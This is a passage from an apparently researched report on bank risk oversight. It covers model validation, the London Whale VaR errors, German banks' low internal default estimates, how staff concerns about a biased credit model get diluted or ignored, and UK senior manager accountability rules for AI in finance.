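- whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether the committee meets more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored 72 banks, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007, on the strength and independence of their risk management. They measured each bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's own score went with a 13.2% fall in its tail risk. For an average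 bank, that would cut the average loss on those worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

A cautious bank may choose both a strong risk function and safe loans, in which case the risk function explains less of the bank's safety. There is some evidence for this, as banks that did worst in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than others in the following decade. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole link between strong risk functions and lower risk, though they admit that the effects of risk appetite and the risk function are very hard to separate.

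The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study that compared banks that the law forced to make changes against banks that already complied and smaller banks that were exempt. Of 120 tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% showed significantly higher risk, and 83% showed no significant effect. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce significantly lower risk in about 2.5% of tests. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that risk fell after the law passed, so simply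 comparing risk before and after would have wrongly suggested that the committees caused the fall.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no fall in risk at banks that had to set up a risk committee. Banks that had done so voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the committee members had risk expertise, although these banks' share prices were more volatile. The researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 committees and concluded that the committees monitored management actively but spent much of their time on tasks set by regulators.

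Board committees are very different from validation units, but the same problem could easily arise in validation. A bank that sets up a validation unit only to satisfy its examiner may get the reporting lines without the benefit.

### Banks' own models report too little risk

Since 2007, large German banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The estimate determines how much capital (shareholders' money) the bank must hold against the loan, so a low estimate saves the bank money. The bank's risk managers validate these models continually, and the supervisor approves each one before the bank may use it to calculate capital.

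Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of default risk with what happened to the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so a firm might borrow from two banks of which only one already had approval. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the bank with approval gained from a low estimate. Its estimates were 22–29% lower than the other bank's for the same firm in the same year. If the other bank estimated a 0.38% chance of default, the bank with approval would estimate about 0.27% to 0.30%.

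If the capital rules had used actual default rates instead of these estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans concerned, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on those still awaiting approval, which suggests that someone at the banks knew the risk. The underreporting was worst where a low estimate saved the most capital.

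When a model was approved, the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly, and the problem was worse in loans the banks made afterwards, so the banks do not seem to have marked their estimates down by hand. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new rules changed the banks' incentives and the models then became worse measures of risk. A bank can produce this result through many small choices that each look defensible to a validator, such as which years of data to use.

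The study does not compare banks with strong and weak validation, so it cannot show how much worse the estimates would have been without validators. But both the banks' own checks and the supervisor missed errors of this size. American banks' trading models have a similar problem. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), underreporting rose 50% after a rule change meant to capture trading risk better.

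### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. A trader in the London branch of its chief investment office, which invests the bank's spare money, held positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk, the most it should expect to lose on 95 out of 100 trading days, and in January 2012 the office exceeded its limit.

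The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that managers largely ignored breaches of the portfolio's risk limits or ended them by raising the limit, according to passages quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Traders, analysts and risk staff all criticised the risk measures as too pessimistic and proposed changes that would lower them. One of these changes, a new value-at-risk model, halved the measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate report. The Risk.net article *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* adds that the bank also wanted to reduce the capital it had to hold.

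The man who built the model for JPMorgan's chief investment office worked for the traders, had never built one of this kind before and felt rushed. An independent review group outside the office checked the model, but JPMorgan admitted in its own January 2013 report that this review was not rigorous enough. The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the office. They noticed operational problems, including spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, but approved the model anyway. The office had pressed them to hurry, and JPMorgan found some evidence that they did and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

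Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that one of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula that lowered the value at risk. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. Instead it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so it halved every movement. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The error may not explain the whole overnight fall, because the method had changed too. A reviewer who worked through one example by hand would have found the mistake in minutes, but someone who reads only the description of a method cannot find it.

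There were other warnings. Insider Monkey reports that another risk model put the possible loss at $6.3 billion, and that a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". When the portfolio reached about 270% of a separate group of limits, Ina Drew, the head of the office, agreed to raise them and said she had "no memory of this limit". On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion in its quarterly report. In the same report it said its disclosure controls were effective, as the SEC, the American securities regulator, noted in an order.

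According to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, the bank's task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses, while the Senate investigators put more weight on staff who wanted lower numbers. Both explanations can be right, because people look harder for some errors than for others. If the faulty formula had doubled the measured risk, the portfolio would have gone further over its limit and the traders would have found the mistake within days. Because it halved the measured risk instead, the error suited everyone in the office, and only the reviewers had a reason to look for it.

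The Senate investigators recommended, among other things, that regulators make banks identify large internal portfolios of derivatives and test their hedging regularly (MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). That would help supervisors find the next portfolio like this, but it would not give a hurried reviewer more time.

### Data, staff and timing

JPMorgan's reviewers relied for evidence on the office they were checking, and many control functions have to do the same. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied lending decisions based entirely on figures entered by loan officers, who earned more if they lent more. Officers increasingly entered an application several times until it passed the cut-off, and applications with more attempts defaulted more often. In the later version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models,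 and Default Rates*, the researchers found that weak performers did this more towards the end of the year, and that it reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A validator who tests a model on such records is testing it on the sales staff's descriptions of customers. To see whether those descriptions are accurate, she has to compare a sample of the records with the original payslips.

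Validators also run out of time. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters, that all need constant validation. Banks seldom publish how many people do this work, but a hypothetical bank shows the problem. If the bank has 120 models that each take eight weeks of a validator's time, and each validator has 40 such weeks a year, it needs 24 validators to test every model annually. With 10 validators, each model waits 2.4 years between tests. If the bank then adds 30 machine learning models that take 16 weeks each, the wait grows to 3.6 years, and a fault that appears at a random moment will last 1.8 years on average before anyone tests the model again. Testing the riskiest models more often makes the others wait even longer.

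The effect of a finding depends on the rank of the person who reports it. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, which counts each bank once a year, the chief risk officer was an executive in only 40% of cases and among the five best-paid in about 20%. Validators rank well below chief risk officers. They have even less influence when they are brought in late. A validator who first sees a model in the week of its launch can still refuse it in theory, but the bank has already paid for the advertising and trained branch staff, so people will ask her for much stronger evidence than they would have three months earlier.

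A separate check can also make the first line less careful. Suppose developers miss 20% of a model's faults and the validator catches 60% of those, so 8% remain. If the developers start skipping tests because they expect the validator to do them, and miss 35% of the faults, 14% remain. If they miss 50%, 20% remain, the same as with careful developers and no validator. Berg cites research in which loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating the subjective part of their assessments. At the bank he studied, the gain from risk managers was far larger than any such loss.

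### The dispute over the three lines

Critics of the three lines model think these failures follow from the model itself. After the interest-rate rigging scandal, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wrote in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It said responsibilities had become blurred and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the business. Howard Davies, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya asked in the title of a 2018 article whether the three lines were a robust framework or "just lines in the sand".

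Defenders of the model can reply that the commission described banks that applied it badly, and that a bank that understaffs its second line would hardly do better without one. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the model in 2020. It removed the word "defence" from the name, stressed that independence does not mean isolation, and allowed firms to combine first- and second-line roles.

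Berg's risk managers had a veto and different incentives from the people they checked, and they reduced defaults substantially. The American banks that were required to appoint committees and risk officers got no measurable benefit. Separation therefore seems to help when the second line can block a decision, and to do little when the bank only creates a new post or committee. Blending the roles is riskier than the institute's wording suggests, because a risk manager who shares the loan officer's targets no longer has an independent incentive to challenge loans.

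### From bad loans to unfair refusals

The researchers measured harm to the bank, so their results apply only partly to fairness. In Berg's study, the bank would blame a risk manager for a default but not for turning away a good customer. On the estimate above, risk managers refused nearly six people who would not have defaulted for each one who would have. That ratio may still make sense for the bank, but Berg did not compare groups of applicants, so his study can't show whether the refusals fell more heavily on some groups.

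Loan officers at that bank had a reason to argue for refused applicants, because each refusal lost them a sale. Someone in the branch may argue for the nurse too, if they want her business. The model refuses her neighbour automatically, and no employee has anything to gain by objecting. If Berg's risk managers were useful because their incentives opposed those of the loan officers, a bank that wants fair refusals needs someone whose job is to argue for the people it turns away. It could judge that person by how many wrong refusals they find, as it judges risk managers by defaults.

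Losses are also easier to detect than unfair refusals, which produce neither a published loss nor a default. JPMorgan's traders could hide their position for a few months, but the bank eventually had to publish the loss. Behn and colleagues could show from borrowers' defaults that the German models were too optimistic.

In one respect, fairness problems may be easier to correct. The German banks had a strong reason to keep their low estimates, whereas the lender gains nothing from the 30-point deduction. Its managers may be indifferent to the deduction, which would make them easier for a validator to persuade. But if a pricing model charged more to customers who rarely compare offers, and those customers tended to belong to one ethnic group, the unfairness would be profitable. The validator would then face the same pressure as JPMorgan's reviewers.

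Behn's method could be useful here too. A supervisor with access to several lenders' scores could compare how the lenders rate the same applicant, and ask why one scores recent movers much lower than the others do. This would not work where the lenders all buy the same score.

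## What happens to a concern after it is raised

A validator can report a fault to a head of model risk, whose job includes taking it further. The case reviewer who first suspects that the 30-point deduction is wrong can usually tell only his line manager, and is unlikely to do so unless he expects it to lead to action.

For oversight, corporate culture can mean what staff expect to happen when they report a problem. Official definitions are broader. The *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) defines risk culture as the norms of behaviour that shape a firm's ability to identify, discuss, escalate and act on its risks. The narrower definition leaves out a good deal, such as which risks a firm is willing to take, but a bank can measure these expectations. It can ask reviewers how likely it is that someone would investigate a concern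 within a month, and whether their manager would hold the report against them. It can then compare the answers with what happened to the last 30 concerns raised.

If reviewers expect the bank to investigate 20% of concerns and it investigated 70%, the bank handles concerns fairly well but hasn't made this known to reviewers. If they expect 70% and it investigated 20%, they will probably report less once they find out. Seeing a colleague's email go unanswered will shape reviewers' expectations more than a statement of values on the intranet.

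### How a concern shrinks on its way up

Suppose that in one month the reviewer sees twelve applicants who recently moved and have sound payslips, but whom the model recommended refusing. He grants the loans and writes to his line manager. The table shows what happens to his concern as it moves up the firm.

| Who writes | What they write | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, to his line manager | "The model marks people down for short address histories. I had twelve good applicants like this, mostly immigrants. Are we refusing others automatically?" | – |
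| Line manager, to the model's owner | "Reviewers feel the model is a bit harsh on short address histories." | The twelve files, the immigrants and the question |
| Model owner, in the issue register | "Query about address input. Accuracy within tolerance. Consider at next redevelopment. Rating: low." | That reviewers think the model is too harsh |
| Risk function, to the risk committee | "Retail scoring models: no high-rated issues open." | The concern itself |

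Nobody in this chain lies. The line manager does not want to accuse a colleague of discrimination based on twelve files. The model owner, the business manager responsible for the model, checks its accuracy because the bank judges him on it. Length of time at an address barely affects accuracy, so his answer is correct but does not address the reviewer's question.

The rating then determines who hears about the concern. According to Laker and colleagues, Commonwealth Bank rated issues by how likely an incident was in the next 12 months and by its potential impact, including financial loss, damage to the bank's reputation and breaches of regulation. A note about possible discrimination would have scored higher on such a scale than a "query about address input", so a line manager's tactful wording could keep the concern off the committee's agenda. The bank also sent incidents that lost more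 than A$1 million to its executive committee, but that rule would not catch this concern. The deduction makes the lender in the staffing example forgo profit, which no accounting system records as a loss.

If the next redevelopment is 14 months away, the model will wrongly refuse another 14,000 recent movers before anyone considers the query. The developers then retrain the model on newer loans, and someone closes the issue because the bank has redeveloped the model. Nobody has tested the address input, so the new model may contain the same deduction.

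The owner could instead propose to accept the risk, which means a manager signs a statement that the bank can tolerate the weakness. This is sensible if the bank bears the consequences, as with a slow computer system, but in this case the recent movers bear them and have not been asked.

A bank can prevent much of this with little effort by attaching the reviewer's original note to the issue at every stage and keeping the issue open until someone answers his question. In this case, an analyst could answer it in a day or so by comparing refusals of recent movers with later repayments by those who narrowly passed.

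### Why people say nothing

Many concerns never get as far as the line manager. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unexamined assumptions that lead employees to see raising a problem as dangerous or improper. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, checked in a survey whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and then developed measures for five of them in two further studies. The five beliefs helped to predict silence beyond what other known factors explained. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog of reading notes, lists them. In the reviewer's position, they would amount to roughly this:

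- someone senior probably feels attached to the model, and will take criticism of it personally;
- he should not speak until he has solid data or a solution;
- he should not go over his manager's head;
- he should not embarrass his manager;
- speaking up will harm his career.

People can hold these beliefs without any bad experience at their current employer, and without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up sometimes "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A new chief executive who promises not to punish anyone may therefore change less than she hopes. Interviews and surveys show that people with these beliefs keep quiet more often, but this evidence cannot establish that they would speak up if their beliefs changed.

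Fear does keep some employees silent. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, the management researchers Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison interviewed 40 employees in financial services and four other industries. The employees' two most common reasons for silence were fear of a negative label and fear of damaging relationships at work, whereas formal protection for whistleblowers mainly addresses fear of dismissal. Employees also held back harmless suggestions for improving a work process.

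Others stay silent because they think nothing will change. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, notes that some research finds this sense of futility a stronger barrier than fear. SIOP, an American society of workplace psychologists, likewise reports some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. The two problems need different remedies. An anonymous hotline helps reviewers who are afraid, but it does little for those who expect no action, and may make things worse if nobody can write back to tell them what happened.

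MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courage people think an act requires, the less often it happens. Danger may deter people, or they may call an act brave because they rarely see anyone do it. If the second explanation is partly right, a bank can make reporting feel ordinary by asking for it routinely, for instance with a box on every tenth file where staff record whether anything about the model looked odd.

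Reviewers who stay silent because they doubt their evidence have a more reasonable motive. A reviewer cannot show from forty files that a model is biased, and waiting for solid data will not help, because the analyst has the data. The bank should therefore ask reviewers to report what they observe and leave the proof to others. This lowers the standard for a report, so more reports will turn out to be wrong.

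Knowing that colleagues have seen the same thing can also keep people quiet. If five reviewers have all noticed the deduction and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If each assumes somebody else has already reported it, and the individual chance drops to 5%, the chance that at least one does falls to 23%.

Finally, staff may keep quiet out of loyalty to their employer's goals, as some professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre suggested. They may do so without feeling guilty. A reviewer who believes the bank wants fast decisions may see half an hour spent on a report about the model as time taken from the applicants in his queue.

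### Ethics staff and engineers

Research on people who raised concerns specifically about AI comes mainly from technology firms and software engineers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers struggled to get ethics onto the agenda of firms focused on product launches, and to express their concerns in numbers where managers used metrics to make decisions. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. The researchers conclude that individuals took on great personal risk when they raised ethical issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

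Similar obstacles arise in a bank. The developer's September deadline can push a concern aside, as a product launch would, and staff may report "accuracy within tolerance" instead of answering the question. Reorganisation may do the most damage to a concern that takes a long time to resolve. If the line manager and the model owner both change jobs before the redevelopment, there may be nobody left at the bank who remembers what the query was about.

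For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to the existence of their industry. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. The researchers therefore recommend helping people gain the power to resolve problems as well as the skill to identify them.

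Neither study measured how often a concern led to a change, and people with frustrating experiences may be more likely to take part in such research. Neither looked at case reviewers in banks. A reviewer in a loan processing centre usually has less bargaining power than the software engineers had, because engineers were hard to replace in those years. Banks, however, have validators, compliance officers and supervisors, which most technology firms lacked. The Australian inquiry gives some idea of how much such functions help.

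### Commonwealth Bank: staff spoke up and little happened

In 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank, which had already been through several scandals. The banking regulator, APRA, appointed Laker, Broadbent and Samuel to find out what was wrong with the bank's governance and culture. They interviewed directors and staff, read board and committee papers, and surveyed staff.

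Employees did raise problems, and people in focus groups said that it felt safe to do so. The chief executive had started a campaign called SpeakUP in 2014, and internal audit recorded 24% more issues in 2016, mainly because business staff were logging more of them. But Laker and colleagues found that the bank put far less effort into resolving the problems people raised. Staff called the number of open issues overwhelming, and the panel describes a sense of learned helplessness in their survey answers. On the narrow definition of culture, staff had learned that the bank would record their concern and thank them without fixing the problem.

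Confidence in the safer channels also depended on rank. About 95% of senior managers thought the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, compared with 68% of middle managers. Case reviewers rank below middle managers, so their confidence may well be even lower. Senior managers design the reporting channels but are the least likely to see why others avoid them.

The money-laundering controls show that a concern can stall even when it comes from internal audit, which is about as independent and senior a source as a bank has.

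| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Internal audit issues a "Red" report, its most serious grade, on the controls |
| December 2014 | Internal audit finds that staff have closed four of five issues without fully addressing the risks |
| 2015 | A second Red report says the earlier issue "has not progressed due to a lack of ownership" |
| September 2016 | A third Red report finds that significant issues from 2013 and 2015 remain |
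| November 2016 | The risk function ranks money-laundering compliance as the bank's top operational risk |
| 2017 | AUSTRAC takes legal action |

The board's audit committee heard about the reports, but it described its own approach as a "light hand on the tiller". Apart from the chair, its members relied on a summary and hardly ever asked for the full text. The managers responsible for the faults did not routinely have to appear before the committee. Nobody told it how often managers had postponed their deadlines, and it did not have to approve the delays. When it discussed the second report in August 2015, it did not formally ask the board's risk committee to reconsider how much risk the bank was running. Risk committee members who did not also sit on the audit committee later could not remember receiving these reports.

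The bank had similar trouble in another unit, where work to close gaps in controls started, and later restarted, only after pressure from outside the business. Managers knew of the gaps in December 2011 but did not act on them until APRA required it a year later. A project to close the gaps ran from May 2013 to January 2015, when the bank ended it even though internal audit had reported too little evidence that the problems were solved. The project restarted after a Red report in October 2015, and the bank confirmed in March 2018 that it had closed the gaps.

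Delays were common for serious audit findings. By October 2017, managers had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the open high-rated issues from the worst audit reports of the previous five years. Over three years, the average time to resolve the two highest grades of issue rose from 200 to 275 days. If the 30-point deduction took 275 days to correct, the lender in the staffing example would wrongly refuse about 9,000 recent movers in the meantime. However, that average covers only the two highest grades, and the lender probably would not rate the deduction that seriously.

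Customers' complaints were no more effective as warnings. The bank received many complaints, but according to a board paper of July 2015 it examined only 3.4% of them for wider patterns. Two years later it had one full-time employee for this work. At that rate, if 100 wrongly refused movers complained in a year, the bank would examine three or four of their complaints, which is too few to find a pattern. The board received no figures on complaints. It saw an overall satisfaction score on which the bank led its main competitors, but an average like this hides a small group of badly treated customers.

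Nearly 80% of the senior leaders interviewed for the inquiry mentioned that they acted with good intent, and one person said that "if everyone has good intent, you won't get punished". Laker and colleagues think this focus on intent distracted staff from whether the bank's systems worked. Intent would be an especially poor guide to whether a model is unfair, since hardly anyone intends a proxy to disadvantage a group.

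Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reports that APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. APRA (2018) also accepted an enforceable undertaking, a promise that the regulator can enforce in court. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed the resulting plan, which an outside consultancy had tracked in thirteen reports. Its chief executive added that the bank still had to show that the changes would last. He was right to be cautious, because the bank had been good at completing lists of actions before.

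This case may not generalise. The panel already knew which warnings had ended in scandal, which made it easier to see which ones had deserved attention. Other banks may have ignored warnings for just as long and been luckier. The concerns described here were about money laundering, insurance and similar matters, and none involved a biased model.

### Two Sigma: a known weakness in trading models

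The American investment manager Two Sigma uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. The SEC said in January 2025 that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of these models in or before March 2019, and that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. Two Sigma repaid affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It settled the charges, so no court ruled on them.

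The delay mattered because, according to the SEC, a former employee took advantage of it. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025) reports that the regulator accuses him of secretly manipulating at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to earn millions of dollars in extra pay. He had created or helped to create the models. If the allegations are correct, the firm had about 32 months to act between its employees' discovery and the first manipulation, and it could have prevented the whole loss.

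A firm can easily postpone this kind of concern without covering it up. In 2019 the vulnerability had not yet harmed anyone, and repairing it would have taken staff away from other work. A manager who put off the repair for a quarter would have seen no harm at the end of it, and could then have put it off again for the same reason. Putting off a correction to the 30-point deduction does harm people every month, but the bank does not see them either.

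The SEC also charged Two Sigma with breaking the whistleblower protection rule, because the firm had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. This requirement did not cause the weakness in the models, but it would have given staff some idea of how the firm regarded people who took concerns outside it.

### No public case of a suppressed warning about AI bias

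There appears to be no public case in which a bank's own staff warned that an AI model was biased and the bank suppressed the warning. Commonwealth Bank's unresolved problems did not concern AI bias, and Two Sigma is an investment manager whose models harmed clients' returns. JPMorgan's staff criticised a risk model because they disliked its high results. The student lender Earnest comes closest on bias, but Massachusetts accused it of failing to test its models, and its employees' worries in internal chats were about underwriters who misapplied adjustments.

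This is only weak evidence that such suppression is rare, because outsiders mostly learn of ignored warnings when a loss or a lawsuit opens a firm's files. Unfair refusals seldom lead to either, and supervisors generally keep what they find at individual banks confidential. In the invented example above, the bank recorded the reviewer's warning as a query, gave it a low rating and later closed it. This was not suppression, and an investigator who read the register would find nothing wrong.

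### Why better detection is not enough

Suppose that staff see 60% of faults, report 50% of those they see, and persuade someone to act on 50% of their reports, and that the bank then properly fixes 80% of the faults it acts on. The share of all faults that the bank corrects is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12%.

The figures are invented, but they allow a bank to compare ways of improving.

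| Change | Faults corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Staff see 90% of faults instead of 60% | 18% |
| Staff see every fault | 20% |
| Staff report 75% of the faults they see | 18% |
| Managers act on 75% of reports | 18% |
| Staff report 75%, and managers act on 75% of reports | 27% |

Before training, staff report 30 of every 100 faults, managers act on 15 and the bank corrects 12. An excellent training course that raised detection to 90% would still leave 82 uncorrected, and that optimistically assumes managers go on acting on half of the reports when there are more of them. If managers only have time for 15 reports, they act on a third of the 45 that staff now make, and the bank still corrects 12 faults. Something like this seems to have happened at Commonwealth Bank, where material issues rose 44% over 11 months while staff were under pressure and issues took longer to resolve.

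Listening has the opposite effect, because it changes how much staff report. If staff report 20% of the faults they see regardless, plus 0.6 percentage points for every percentage point of past reports that managers acted on, they report 50% when managers act on half, as in the example. If managers act on 75%, staff report 65% of what they see and the bank corrects 23% of faults, more than the 18% in the table. If managers act on only 25%, reporting falls to 35% and the bank corrects 4% of faults. The size of the effect is a guess, but research on futility supports its direction.

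A bank cannot get these numbers from its issue register, which records only reported faults. In the example, managers act on half of the entries and fix 80% of those, so the register shows that the bank corrected 40% of the concerns it received. That rate looks respectable for a list that includes minor queries, but the register omits the 70 faults in every 100 that nobody saw or reported. To estimate that share, the bank can give reviewers a set of files with the same planted fault, ask them afterwards whether they noticed a pattern, and count how many of those who did told anyone.

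## How accountability rules, pay and supervision shape a firm's culture

Laws, bonus schemes and supervisors can all influence what staff expect to happen when they raise a concern. Hardly any studies have measured whether any of these leads staff to report unfair models, so the evidence mostly concerns other kinds of misconduct.

### A named manager who answers for the model

In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

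Under the regime described in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), regulators approve a firm's most senior people. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to fulfil them. Firms must also make a senior manager responsible for certain subjects, including the firm's culture and the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements. Below them, firms themselves certify each year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

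Suppose the nurse's bank is British and the head of retail lending is accountable for its loan decisions. If he reads the reviewer's note about the 30-point deduction, the FCA can later ask what he did about it. That gives him a personal reason to have an analyst check the deduction, but also a reason to prefer not to receive such notes. His duty to take reasonable steps partly counters this, because deliberately staying ignorant is hardly a reasonable step. However, the FCA has to prove that he failed in this duty, and an entry of "accuracy within tolerance" in the issue register would help his defence.

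It can also be unclear who answers for an AI model when the head of lending uses it, the chief operations officer runs the technology, and another senior manager is responsible for model risk. Addleshaw Goddard notes that it is difficult to identify the right person. A law-firm article on Mondaq argues that spreading responsibility across departments also weakens the sense of ownership that makes staff intervene when something feels wrong. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for it.

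### Whether the regime changes behaviour

In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94% of the senior managers who took part said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms concerned. That matters less than the fact that these managers were telling their own supervisor whether its rules worked. A well-chosen sample of 140 firms is large enough to estimate such a share to within a few percentage points.

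The PRA also found that executives' pay fell after bad events, but it could not tell whether the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent. Firms made limited use of their duty to notify regulators of misconduct. Some people worried that firms would avoid risk by appointing senior managers who resembled the existing ones and would probably share their blind spots.

Few managers had faced penalties under the regime by September 2020. Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. This old count comes from a compliance consultancy. It is also weak evidence about the roughly 48,000 firms that had joined only nine months earlier. The regime can also deter managers without many fines if they believe the threat is real.

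The penalty most relevant to AI came in 2023, when the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. A senior manager who accepts a model supplier's assurances about fairness without testing them would be in a similar position, although customers would probably take longer to notice an unfair model than the TSB fault, which they noticed within hours.

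Managers may also be penalised for withholding information from regulators. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine the chief executive of a small investment bank £99,600 over disclosure failures, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. He has challenged the decision before a tribunal. No public case under the regime appears to concern a manager who ignored a warning about a biased model.

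### Parliament, the FCA and a lighter regime

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee ended a year-long inquiry into AI in finance by accusing regulators of a risky "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they answer for. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the criticism, saying that existing rules already cover AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the FCA relies mainly on the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

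The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, also cover tools that only support staff decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), so the nurse's bank could not avoid them by pointing to its reviewers. Good practice includes testing outcomes for different kinds of consumers and defining in advance what triggers escalation. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), firms should expect to have to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable. One firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch, but the FCA thinks many others still under-invest in governance (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)).

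The examples create no new requirements, so they are a weaker answer to the committee. A manager can read them and still not know how much testing counts as reasonable steps. But a firm could follow a precise list and still miss the 30-point deduction.

The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses under its incident rules (Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). A payment agent nearly sending money to the wrong account clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a bank would report a scoring model that has run smoothly for a year while wrongly refusing 1,000 people a month.

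The government and regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. Most of the 58 responses described in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) favoured removing annual certification from the law, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought it supports individual accountability below senior level. The majority view is unsurprising, since firms bear the cost of certification and provided many of the responses. Even so, a certificate that managers sign thousands of times probably does little.

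In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification. Legal 500's *Financial Conduct Authority And Prudential Regulation Authority Propose Significant Streamlining* (2026) reports that firms would also need only to notify them of some senior appointments, including the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees. These people would remain personally accountable, but a regulator would no longer vet them before they start. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) notes that the chief operations role would still need approval, partly because of risks from frontier AI. The regulators have operational and cyber risks in mind, but if a model is unfair, a weak audit chair could do as much harm as a weak chief operations officer.

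### Australia and Singapore

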